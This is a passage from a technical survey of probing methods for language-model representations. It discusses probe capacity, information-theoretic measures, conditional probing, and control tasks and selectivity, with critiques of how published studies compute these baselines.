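The training data do not determine which regularity that is. The probe can fit any labelling of the 300 training prompts plus one new prompt, so some weight vectors with perfect training accuracy label the new prompt plus, and others label it minus. Cover called such a new example ambiguous. His formula implies that if the labels are random but the probe happens to fit them, about half of new examples are still ambiguous at 12,288 training examples, three per activation. He left out two things that help in practice. Examples of one category tend to cluster, and training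 tends to place the boundary midway between the categories. Held-out accuracy on a few hundred prompts therefore depends on the geometry of the data and the training method as well as the linear form.

The shared regularity may be the property itself or anything that accompanies it in both sets of prompts. Held-out scoring cannot distinguish these cases because both sets normally come from the same source. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) states that estimates of usable information (defined below) assume the training and held-out data are identically distributed.

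Testing on held-out sentences also doesn't reveal whether a probe has memorised words. Cover's count shows how many words a linear probe can memorise. If each word had one fixed vector and the vectors were in general position, a probe on 4,096 activations could fit any noun-or-not labels for 4,096 different words, even if the vectors were random. That many words is enough to cover most of running English text.

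### Stretching and rotating the representation

A linear probe is also insensitive to much of a representation's geometry. Let M be an invertible matrix, and replace every vector h with Mh. M might rotate the space, stretch some axes a thousandfold or tilt them towards each other. If the original probe had weights A, a new probe with weights AM⁻¹ gives

(AM⁻¹)(Mh) = Ah

so its scores are identical. Every function a linear probe could compute before the change is still available afterwards, and the lowest loss it can reach is the same.

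An unregularised linear probe therefore cannot show how prominent a property is. If nothing else interferes, it can decode a property that moves one activation between −0.01 and 0.01 as well as one that moves it between −1 and 1. Ignoring prominence is reasonable if the question is what a later matrix multiplication in the model could extract, since that multiplication could also undo M.

Researchers often add an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The probe needs a weight of 2 in the first case and 200 in the second to give scores of 2 and −2, so the sum of squares rises from 4 to 40,000. The penalty therefore favours properties that vary widely. In general, the penalty changes from ‖A‖² to ‖AM⁻¹‖², and these are equal for every A only if M is orthogonal. Only rotations and reflections are harmless when the penalty's strength is fixed. Stretching all axes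 equally is also harmless if the researcher adjusts the strength to match.

With only a few hundred prompts, even a probe without a penalty loses its invariance in practice. Many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and the cross-entropy has no minimum because it keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow. The final probe therefore depends on the optimiser and on when training stops, and the scale of the activations affects both.

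### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

The arguments so far assume that a probe's capacity is a problem. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* takes the opposite view. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation R contains about a property T, the paper argues, then the quantity to estimate is the mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

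H(T) is the entropy of the property, which measures in bits how uncertain it is before anyone looks at the representation. H(T | R) is the uncertainty left afterwards. Computing it would require the true probability p of each label given the vector, which nobody knows. A probe supplies its own probability q, and its average cross-entropy on new data is

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here averaged over all vectors. It measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as the true uncertainty, so

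I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

In the paper's English data, part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. By this estimate, BERT's vectors contain at least 3.38 bits about part of speech. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would have given an estimate of 3.11 bits, and the 0.27-bit difference would be due to the probe alone. A probe that scores better on new data always gives a tighter estimate, so the paper recommends using the best one available, however complex it is. It also argues that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it.

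If one accepts the definition, this argument is sound, but the same paper shows that the definition makes the answer trivial. It assumes that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context. There are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors, so a coincidence is very unlikely if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. BERT is then invertible, and someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence S from its vectors. Applying the data processing inequality in both directions gives

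I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

The two quantities must be equal, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much about syntax as the sentence does.

By this argument, a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT, because it would give the same result for any other invertible encoding. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that giving each sentence a different integer would preserve as much information as BERT does. Pimentel and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the mutual-information paper, agree in *Pareto Probing* that choosing probes only for their performance reveals nothing about the representation.

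### How much BERT adds to the word itself

To put the estimates in perspective, the mutual-information paper compares each representation with a simplified version of itself. A control function c removes part of the information in R, here everything except the identity of the word. The gain is the difference:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

With perfect probes, this is how much the rest of the sentence reveals about a word's tag once the word is known.

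The experiments used a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 MLP probes with different settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. One control replaced each word with its vector from fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. For part of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. The largest gain was 8.8% of the tag entropy, in Korean. For labeling the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, but the largest gain was 12%, in English.

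The paper concludes that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline, and that part of speech is a poor choice of probing task because most words are unambiguous. The first conclusion is less well supported than the second, because the estimates of gain can be too low. In Turkish, the estimated gain for part of speech was −0.13 bits. A true gain cannot be negative, so this estimate must be too low by at least 0.13 bits, almost as much as the whole English gain of 0.16.

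A second control gives more reason for doubt. It assigned each word an arbitrary vector, initially random, that represents only the word's identity. If every word also has its own fastText vector, both controls contain the same information about the tag and should give the same result. In Tamil, however, the remaining uncertainty about the tag was 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 bits with arbitrary vectors. FastText gives similar words similar vectors, so a probe trained on only 6,329 words can guess the tags of words it has rarely or never seen. The probes had in effect measured how easily they could extract the information from limited data. The paper acknowledges this problem and calls for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

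### Information that a particular kind of probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a definition that could serve. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V can reach:

H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of E[−log f(T | R)]

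Strictly, H_V(T | R) is a lower limit that predictors in V may approach without reaching. The usable information, or V-information, is H_V(T) − H_V(T | R), where H_V(T) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

A small example shows how much the probe family matters. Suppose a representation has three activations, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Activations a and b are independent, and a yes-or-no property equals a × b, so it has an entropy of 1 bit. Activation c is a noisy copy of the property that agrees with it 75% of the time, whatever a and b are.

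As with the matching activations discussed earlier, an MLP probe can predict the property with certainty and use the full 1 bit, but a linear probe gains nothing from a and b. The linear probe's best strategy is to put a weight of ln 3, about 1.10, on c and zero on the others, which gives the correct answer a probability of 75%. Its expected cross-entropy is then

0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) ≈ 0.81 bits

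so it can use only 0.19 bits.

Suppose a later layer replaces a with the product a × b. Anyone who knows b and the product can recover a, so the total information is the same, but a linear probe can now use all of it. A third representation has only one activation, which agrees with the property 90% of the time.

| Representation | Usable by linear probes | Usable by MLP probes |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |
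| a × b, b and c | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One copy, 90% accurate | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |

The noisy copy ranks above the original representation under linear probes and below it under MLP probes. Both results are correct, so a claim that one representation contains "more" about a property is incomplete unless it specifies a family of probes.

The second row also shows that processing can create usable information, although it can never create mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could learn as much from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but a realistic reader can use only the plain text. Their theory likewise treats a network's layers as computations that make information easier to use. How much usable information a layer holds is therefore a meaningful question for probing, despite the data-processing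 argument.

The definition uses the best predictor in the family, which nobody can find exactly from finite data. For neural networks, *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the usual substitute as training a model and measuring its cross-entropy on held-out examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information directly from a sample. The bound grows with the family's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the family can fit random labels. Cover's result implies that with 300 training examples, half of them labelled plus, a linear probe on 4,096 activations would appear to use a full bit of information however the labels were assigned.

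For linear regression, Xu and colleagues obtain a bound that does not depend on the number of activations, but it requires a cap on the size of the weights. In a wide model, this cap limits capacity in a way that linearity alone does not. It also makes the result depend on the scale of the representation, as an L2 penalty does. The guarantee is of little use for small samples. If no input vector or target is longer than 1, the usable information cannot exceed 0.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but with 300 examples and 90% confidence the bound allows an error of about 1.8 nats.

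### Conditional probing

Usable information still includes whatever a probe gains by looking up each word's usual tag. Hewitt and colleagues proposed conditional probing to remove this gain. They train one probe on a baseline B joined to the representation R, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros, then subtract the second probe's score from the first's. In their experiments, B is the word's vector from the model's input layer, before the model adds any context.

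Earlier studies usually trained one probe on R alone and another on B alone. In that comparison, a representation that encodes only the tags that word identity leaves undetermined would score worse than the baseline, because most words are unambiguous, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. Conditional probing only requires the representation to add that information to the baseline.

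The gain in the mutual-information paper also came from two separate probes. For ordinary mutual information, subtracting their results is correct, because R contains everything in c(R). With a limited family of probes, the word's identity may be harder to read from R than from the baseline, and then the subtraction penalises R. This may partly explain the negative gains in Turkish and other languages.

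Hewitt and colleagues tested linear probes on ELMo. When they subtracted the baseline's score from each layer's score, the first layer had 0.20 bits of usable information about part of speech beyond the baseline, and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the difference between the layers. In RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information being lost was mainly what was already available in the input layer. For named entities and sentiment, the method did not change the trends across layers.

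The method removes only what the researcher puts into the baseline. For example, a baseline containing only the current word will not reveal that a probe uses neighbouring words to learn the task. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family of probes as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property, to be chosen for reasons outside the theory. On this view, a linear probe tests whether the property can be read using weighted sums, and it needs no special protection against learning.

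### How much data the probe needs

Usable information doesn't account for how many labelled examples a probe needs. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, propose a measure that does, called Bayesian mutual information. They model the probe as a learner that starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its possible weights, and updates it on N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is the learner's cross-entropy without the representation minus its cross-entropy with it, both measured after those N examples. For their probes, this value is zero when there is no data. As N grows, it approaches ordinary mutual information if the probe can represent the true distribution, and usable information if it cannot.

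This measure can be negative, because a learner with little data can find misleading patterns. The researchers trained linear and MLP probes on amounts of data ranging from one example to a whole corpus. With few examples, the probes predicted English dependency labels less well from BERT and its relatives than with no representation, while fastText already helped. As the data increased, random word vectors slowly approached fastText's score for part of speech, which the theory predicts for two encodings of the same words.

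Pimentel and Cotterell consider it arbitrary to restrict probes to linear functions, and limit the data instead. But their measure also depends on an arbitrary choice, the prior, which affects the results until there is enough data to outweigh it. Their MLP probes used a Gaussian prior on the weights, which is equivalent to an L2 penalty. Multiplying every activation by ten could therefore change the results, even though the representation would contain the same information. Description length and Pareto scores, which are also meant to measure ease of extraction, depend on similar choices.

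Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that, even with these refinements, a probe may still learn the task from the correct labels used to train it. They propose training the language model itself with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. Two checkpoints of the open model OLMo each scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic, but after training with rewards for correct answers, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Random rewards also produced large gains in some later checkpoints. Because the method changes the model's weights, it measures what further training can bring out of a model rather than what a frozen representation contains.

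## Random labels: control tasks and selectivity

Mathematics limits what a probe could learn in principle, but how much a given probe learns by itself from a given representation has to be measured. Researchers usually do this by training the probe on a task that the model cannot have learned. Hewitt and Liang introduced the best-known task of this kind, the control task, which keeps the sentences of a real task and replaces the labels with random ones.

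### How to build a control task

The control task for part-of-speech tagging gives each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabels the corpus to match. If "run" draws the determiner tag, it counts as a determiner in every sentence, whether it is a noun or a verb in context. The draw weights the 45 tags by their real frequencies, so common tags stay common.

Dependency edges, where the probe picks each word's parent, needed a different scheme. Each distinct word was assigned one of three rules with equal probability: its parent is always itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last. In "Soon she was running the office", if "the" has the first-word rule, its parent is "Soon". A parent at a fixed random position would not work because sentences differ in length. The resulting links need not form a tree.

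The task is learnable because each distinct word, or word type, has a fixed label. If every occurrence had its own random label, the training sentences wouldn't help a probe predict labels in new sentences. With one label per word type, a probe can do well on new sentences, but only if it recognises each word and has memorised that word's label, because the labels don't depend on grammar.

The design also limits how accurate a probe can be on the control task. Some words in the held-out sentences never appear in training, so the probe can only guess their labels. Its highest expected accuracy is the share of held-out words that appeared in training, plus the share it guesses correctly from the rest. If training covered 97% of the words and one guess in ten were right, the limit would be 97.3%. The real task has no such limit, since a probe may be able to tag an unfamiliar word from its ending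 or context.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang proposed that researchers should prefer selective probes, which do well on the real task and badly on the control.

### What the probes memorised from ELMo

They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, using a linear probe for tags, a bilinear probe for edges, and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units for both. The table gives each probe's percent accuracy on held-out sentences, with no added limits on probe capacity.

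| Probe | Tags: real | Tags: control | Selectivity | Edges: real | Edges: control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The paper's table gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 6.6 at these settings. The text mistakenly reports 16.7, which is the table's figure for a bilinear probe trained with dropout. This error makes the bilinear probe look far better at resisting memorisation than it was.

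For tags, the one-layer MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control. Hewitt and Liang infer that the small gain on the real task may come from the MLP's greater expressivity rather than from extra information it extracted from ELMo. For edges, the MLP gains 3.3 points on the real task, which is harder to dismiss, but it also gains 10.6 on the control. The linear probe's 71.2% on the tag control shows that linear probes can memorise too, since a probe that had memorised nothing would score far lower with 45 possible tags.

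ELMo's selectivity of 26.0 doesn't measure how many points its knowledge of grammar contributes. A rule that gives each word its most frequent tag scores some 21 points higher on the real task than the linear probe does on the control task. Real tags are easier to memorise than random ones because they follow patterns. ELMo builds its word vectors from characters, and most English words ending in "-ly" are adverbs, so a probe can learn the tags of many such words at once, whereas it has to learn random labels word by word. Control accuracy can therefore understate how much a probe gains from word identity on the real task.

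The MLP's 92.8% accuracy on the control task shows that it could have tagged most words from memory, but not that it did so when a better cue was available.

Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. The control for edges has only three rules, so guessing is right about a third of the time, and a probe has less to memorise for each word than with 45 tags. That may be why the one-layer MLP was more accurate on the edge control than on the real task. A negative selectivity doesn't mean that the vectors lack syntax, and a selectivity of 6.6 for edges is not comparable to 26.0 for tags.

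### Which limits on capacity helped

Narrowing the hidden layer was the most effective limit for tagging. It raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 and reduced accuracy by 0.2 points. Hewitt and Liang concluded that MLP probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, have far more capacity than tagging requires.

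The paper gives the width of the narrow MLP as 10 units in one place and 45 in another. If it was 10, the MLP had exactly as many weights as the rank-10 linear probe and differed only in its non-linearity. The MLP scored 80.6% on the control task, against 64.0% for the linear probe, so the non-linearity alone would account for nearly 17 points of memorisation. This would be direct evidence against measuring a probe's capacity by its number of weights.

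Weight decay, the L2 penalty on the probe's weights, worked better for edges. A strength of 0.1 raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy on the real task from 92.3% to 90.5%. Only a narrow range of strengths gave this benefit, so a researcher would have to search for a suitable value.

Training on less data also made the tagging probes more selective. Hewitt and Liang cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 or 400, and suggest that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a list. But part of the effect comes from the control task itself, because a smaller training set contains fewer distinct words. This lowers the maximum possible control accuracy and so raises selectivity, even if the probe's capacity hasn't changed. In edge prediction, smaller training sets badly hurt accuracy on the real task.

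Dropout was the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did little to make the MLPs more selective. It sets a random share of the activations to zero at each training step, so that the probe cannot depend on any one of them. With 40% dropout, the one-layer MLP's tagging accuracy rose from 97.3% to 97.5%, but its control accuracy rose more, from 92.8% to 93.4%. Researchers use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test scores. Memorising one label per word creates little such gap, because most of the same words appear in the test sentences, so there is little reason to expect dropout to discourage it.

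Dropout raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 and the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7, while slightly improving the bilinear probe's accuracy on the real task. With weight decay, the setting Hewitt and Liang picked as most suitable for the bilinear probe, its selectivity was only 7.9. Their general claim that well-chosen limits beat dropout therefore holds for the MLPs and for tagging with the linear probe, but not for predicting edges with the bilinear probe.

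Stopping training early had little effect on tagging, but it made the MLPs more selective for edges. Across all these settings, linear and bilinear probes were the most selective, while MLPs were the most accurate on edges. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about syntax, in which case an MLP may be the better choice.

### Comparing layers and an untrained network

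Earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the first layer merely makes it easier to tell which word a vector represents, because it is closer to the input. They compared both layers with Proj0, a network with the same kind of recurrent layer as ELMo but with random weights. Proj0 takes ELMo's trained word vectors as input, but it has learned nothing about context.

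In the next table, the control accuracies come from subtracting each selectivity from the real accuracy.

| Representation | Linear: real | Control | Selectivity | MLP: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

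Probes on ELMo's second layer are hardly more accurate on the real task than probes on the random network, and the MLP probe is slightly less accurate. But the second layer gives higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang argue that because probes have more trouble recovering word identity from this layer, they must reach the same accuracy by relying on something ELMo learned about parts of speech.

This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Almost all of the difference in selectivity comes from the control task, so the comparison mainly shows that word identity fades from layer to layer. A linear probe on the second layer still memorised enough random tags to score 65.2% on the control task, and real tags are easier to memorise. Conditional probing, which gives the probe the word's identity in advance, later halved the first layer's lead, so word identity accounted for only part of it.

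For edges, accuracy alone distinguishes ELMo's trained layers from Proj0. The bilinear probe found 79.9% of parents from Proj0, 89.7% from ELMo's first layer and 84.5% from the second. The paper states that the second layer was more selective than the first under every probe, but its table shows an exception for the bilinear probe, whose selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

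### Word identity comes from the representation

Accuracy on the control task depends on the vectors as well as the probe, which complicates the whole method. Linear probes of the same capacity scored 75.7%, 71.2% and 65.2% depending on which vectors they read, and the layer comparison already relies on this variation. Yet Hewitt and Liang also write that only the probe can learn a control task, as if control accuracy measured the probe alone.

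To solve a control task, a probe must identify the word that the vector h represents and then apply C, the mapping from words to the labels that the researchers drew at random. Only C is certain to be absent from the model. The word's identity comes from the representation, and we would expect a good language model to preserve it. The assumption that makes BERT invertible in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* also implies that some function id recovers the word from its vector. C(id(h)) then gives the right control label for every word that has one, so in the information-theoretic sense the vectors contain the random labels as fully as the real ones.

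If a representation stored only each word's identity, in an easily read form, almost any probe would reach high control accuracy on it. Even a very powerful probe would have low control accuracy on a representation that kept each word's part of speech but not its identity. The same probe would therefore look unselective on the first representation and selective on the second.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran into this problem in *Probing via Prompting*, using the 12-layer version of the language model GPT-2. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to tag, and trained 200 artificial input vectors, placed before the text, to make it predict the right tag next. These vectors took the place of an attached classifier, and GPT-2's own weights did not change. They compared this prompting probe with an MLP and a linear probe, on both the trained model and a copy with random weights.

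| Probe | Trained: real | Trained: control | Random: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the random network, the prompting probe was barely better than always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.58%. The same happened on four other tasks, including labelling the types of named entities. By this test, the prompting probe learned the least on its own and was the most selective of the three. On the trained network, however, it had the highest control accuracy and the lowest selectivity, at 19.80, compared with 24.43 for the MLP and 40.81 for the linear probe.

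Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. The table supports this, since all three probes did much worse on the control when GPT-2's weights were random. But this does not show that the prompting probe learns little. Li and colleagues drew the random tags long after GPT-2's training had ended, so the 200 input vectors must have learned them, relying on GPT-2 to recognise the words. The low score on the random network may only show that the artificial inputs cannot steer a network with random weights. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation and acknowledge that their method may still learn the task.

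Given this objection, control accuracy measures how much a probe can memorise from particular vectors, so it is still useful for judging a score from those same vectors. Comparing a linear probe with an MLP on one layer of ELMo is sound in this respect, because both probes have the same information about word identity. Between layers or models, the vectors differ, and a difference in selectivity may reflect how easily a probe can read word identity from each.

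### Three controls with one name

Researchers now use "control task" and "selectivity" for experiments that differ in what they assign random labels to and where they score the probe. These differences determine whether the control can measure the probe's capacity.

| A random label for each | Scored on | What a high control score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Word type | New sentences, mostly with the same words | The probe can recognise words and memorise their labels |
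| Example | The training examples | The probe can fit arbitrary labels |
| Example | Held-out examples | A flaw in the experiment, or luck |

Hewitt and Liang's design gives each word type a random label. They contrast it with an earlier experiment in which other researchers gave every training image its own random label and found that image classifiers could fit them all. Training accuracy on labels assigned to individual examples measures raw capacity, as Cover's count does for linear probes, and later work uses it to measure a probe's complexity. It does not measure whether the probe's memory would help with new data.

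Scoring the same per-example labels on held-out examples removes the connection to capacity. Suppose label k occurs with probability pₖ and the probe predicts it for a share qₖ of the held-out examples. The probe's predictions depend only on the vectors and the training labels. The held-out labels are independent of both, so the expected accuracy is

q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₖpₖ

If the K labels are equally likely, every p is 1/K, so the sum is 1/K whatever the probe predicts. If they are not equally likely, the sum cannot exceed the largest p, which is the expected score from always guessing the most common label. With balanced labels, a linear probe, a large MLP and a lookup table that has memorised every training example have the same expected score, so subtracting it from the real score only corrects for chance.

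Repeating the shuffle many times still shows how far scores can stray from chance by luck, which is the basis of a standard significance test. Shuffled labels can also expose mistakes, such as trying thirty layers and reporting whichever scores best on the test data. A researcher who does this will score above chance even on shuffled labels.

A probe can do better than chance on a control task's test data only if the items given random labels in training appear there again. Words in ordinary text usually recur in this way. But if each word occurs only once in a dataset, a random label per word type is also a random label per example, and a probe can do no better than chance on held-out words.

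### Controls that still use word types

*Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) keeps the original design for tagging, with 17 tags, and trains on the control task for as many steps as the real task took. This is fair in one sense, but arbitrary labels usually take longer to learn, so a low control score may mean that the probe could have memorised them with more training.

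Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, assigned random tags to the words of six languages and trained MLP probes with 50 hidden units on seven language models. Selectivity was positive at every layer in five of the languages, but not in Igbo. The models also tagged Igbo less accurately, and it belongs to a language family with little training data. The control can show that these probes did better on real tags than they could by memorising arbitrary ones, which is useful to know because an MLP could have memorised many of them.

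Aduah and Meyer also found that selectivity is low in the early layers, rises through the middle ones, levels off in the deeper ones and falls slightly at the end. They take this as a sign that the deeper layers encode more syntax. But early layers tend to make word identity easy to read, as they do in ELMo, which raises accuracy on the control task and lowers selectivity even where accuracy on the real task is high. The pattern may therefore partly reflect the loss of word identity in later layers.

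For their other two tasks, they compared the trained models with networks that had random weights, rather than using control tasks. A news topic belongs to a whole article, and the name of a person or place may span several words, so neither has an obvious unit that could carry a fixed random label and reappear in new text.

### Held-out shuffles in studies of recent models

Many current studies probe for properties of whole prompts, questions or videos, and the control tasks researchers choose for these often cannot measure probe capacity. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied vision-language models that produce a series of vectors, instead of words, before answering a question about an image. They trained linear probes to predict the answer letter (A to D) from either the state just before the answer or the vector that the model feeds back to itself. Across five versions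 of the model, the probes' accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 69.1% on the state and from 32.5% to 41.9% on the vector.

As a control, they gave each of the 191 questions one random letter and ran the same five-fold cross-validation, in which each question is held out once. They state that above-chance accuracy on this control would reveal the probe's capacity. But no question appears in both the training and the test folds, so the expected score is 25% for any probe. With 2,048 activations and fewer than 191 training questions, a linear probe can easily memorise the random letters it is trained on, but its accuracy on held-out questions would not show this.

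Zhang and colleagues report that selectivity exceeded 25 points at the answer state and stayed below 10 at the feedback vector for every version. For the version where the probe reached 41.9% accuracy at the feedback vector, this implies a control accuracy above 31.9%, which is about two standard errors above chance for 191 questions. Probe capacity cannot raise the expected control accuracy, so the most likely reason is a lucky draw of random labels. Averaging over many random assignments would remove this effect.

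Their uniform random letters are also too weak a baseline. A was the correct answer to 71 of the 191 questions, so always guessing A scores 37.2%. Most of the feedback-vector probes did no better than that, which supports the paper's view that the answer is not readable from those vectors. At the answer state, the weakest probe beats the 25% expected from uniform guessing by 23.7 points, but it beats always guessing A by only 11.5.

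With regression probes, overfitting can even raise selectivity when the shuffled control is scored on held-out data. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used linear regression to predict 58 psychological properties of words, such as how concrete or how pleasant people find them, from each layer of ten language models. They scored the probes by R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, on words not used in training. They then shuffled the ratings among the words, retrained the probes, and defined selectivity as the real R² minus the shuffled R².

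On held-out data, R² is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. The shuffled scores ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so subtracting them always raised the result. A probe with a real R² of 0.50 and a shuffled R² of −0.10 would get a selectivity of 0.60. The more a probe overfits the shuffled ratings, the lower its shuffled R² and the higher its selectivity. This is the opposite of Hewitt and Liang's design, in which a probe that memorises more is less selective.

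The choice of score affects some of the study's conclusions about where models store meaning. Among BERT-type models, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 29.66% of cases according to raw R², but in only 7.41% according to selectivity. Other findings hold under both scores. For example, showing the model each word in a sentence instead of alone raised the median selectivity by 0.112 and the raw R² by 0.106. Tikhomirova and Wulff's control can confirm that the real ratings are predictable at all. For comparing layers, raw R² seems the safer measure, because subtracting the control score adds a different amount wherever the probes overfit differently.

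Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, probed video-language models for whether the part of a video shown so far contains the evidence needed to answer a question. They held out whole videos for testing. In nine tests, linear probes reached an AUC between 0.722 and 0.985. When they shuffled the labels within groups of related examples, the AUC fell to between 0.484 and 0.578. They describe the shuffle as a basic null and rely on other controls for their main argument.

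The AUC of 0.578 on shuffled labels is above chance. Shuffling within a group preserves the group's share of positive labels, so the probe may have learned to recognise features of groups with many positives. With the real labels, the AUC in that test was 0.827, well above what such features would explain.

A stronger control in the same study keeps the frames identical and changes the question. It uses two questions about one video and two clips from that video, each containing the evidence for only one of the questions. If the activations only stored the question and the clip separately, a linear probe would add a score for the question to a score for the clip, and switching questions would shift the total by the same amount for both clips. That shift would be in the right direction for one clip and the wrong direction for the other, so the probe would be right in 50% of switches. On natural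 footage, its score moved in the right direction in 66.1% of switches.

Matching a question to a clip requires a combination that weighted sums cannot compute, as with the two matching activations. Because the probe in Ben-Ami and colleagues' test is linear, the model must have combined the question and the clip before the probe read the result. The test does not show that training taught the model to do so, because a network with random weights also mixes its inputs.

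### Controls based on position

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found a counterpart to the word type in a setting without obvious word labels. When a language model reasons step by step before answering, it produces a hidden state for each word or word fragment of the reasoning. They copied each of these states into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. For each of 25 tasks, they trained linear probes to predict this label from the state alone and tested them on new questions. The average AUC was 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

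States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by estimating a state's position in the reasoning and predicting the usual success rate for that position. Positions, unlike questions, recur in the test data, so a control task can assign each position a random label that a probe can memorise.

Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls on this basis. The origin control gives every state at a given position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang gave every occurrence of a word the same random tag. It measures how well the probe can recognise positions and memorise their labels. The average control AUC was 0.615 for LLaMA and 0.599 for Qwen, so even these linear probes learned some arbitrary labels. That left selectivities of 0.221 and 0.197.

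The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, separately in each fold. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer correspond to individual states. A probe can beat chance only by predicting those success rates, so the control measures how much of the real score this suspected shortcut could explain. The control AUC was 0.552 for LLaMA and 0.532 for Qwen, and the mean selectivities were 0.284 and 0.263.

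Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, but it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a causal judgment task. That probe had an AUC of 0.524 and did slightly worse than its origin control. So for most tasks, position accounts for little of what the probes predict.

The controls do not test for shortcuts unrelated to position. If more states recover the answer on easier questions, a probe could score well by recognising those questions from the activations. Shuffling labels across questions at the same position also removes the link between a question's difficulty and its labels, so such a probe would still beat both controls. Shuffling labels within each question would preserve its success rate and show how much of the score its difficulty explains.

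## Random trees: a test of the orthogonal constraint

Limisiewicz and Mareček tested their probes on random trees, because random labels for single words don't suit a probe that predicts a whole tree. If the orthogonal structural probe (a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each axis) learns less by itself than the ordinary one, it should fit random trees less closely and do about as well on real ones. It did both, by a modest margin. The result is puzzling because the two probes can express exactly the same distances for a single task.

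### The experiment

Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes on each of the 24 layers of BERT large, using 12,543 sentences from the English Web Treebank. Six of the eight tasks used real structures and two used randomly generated trees. For word position, "depth" is a word's index in the sentence and "distance" is how many places apart two words are.

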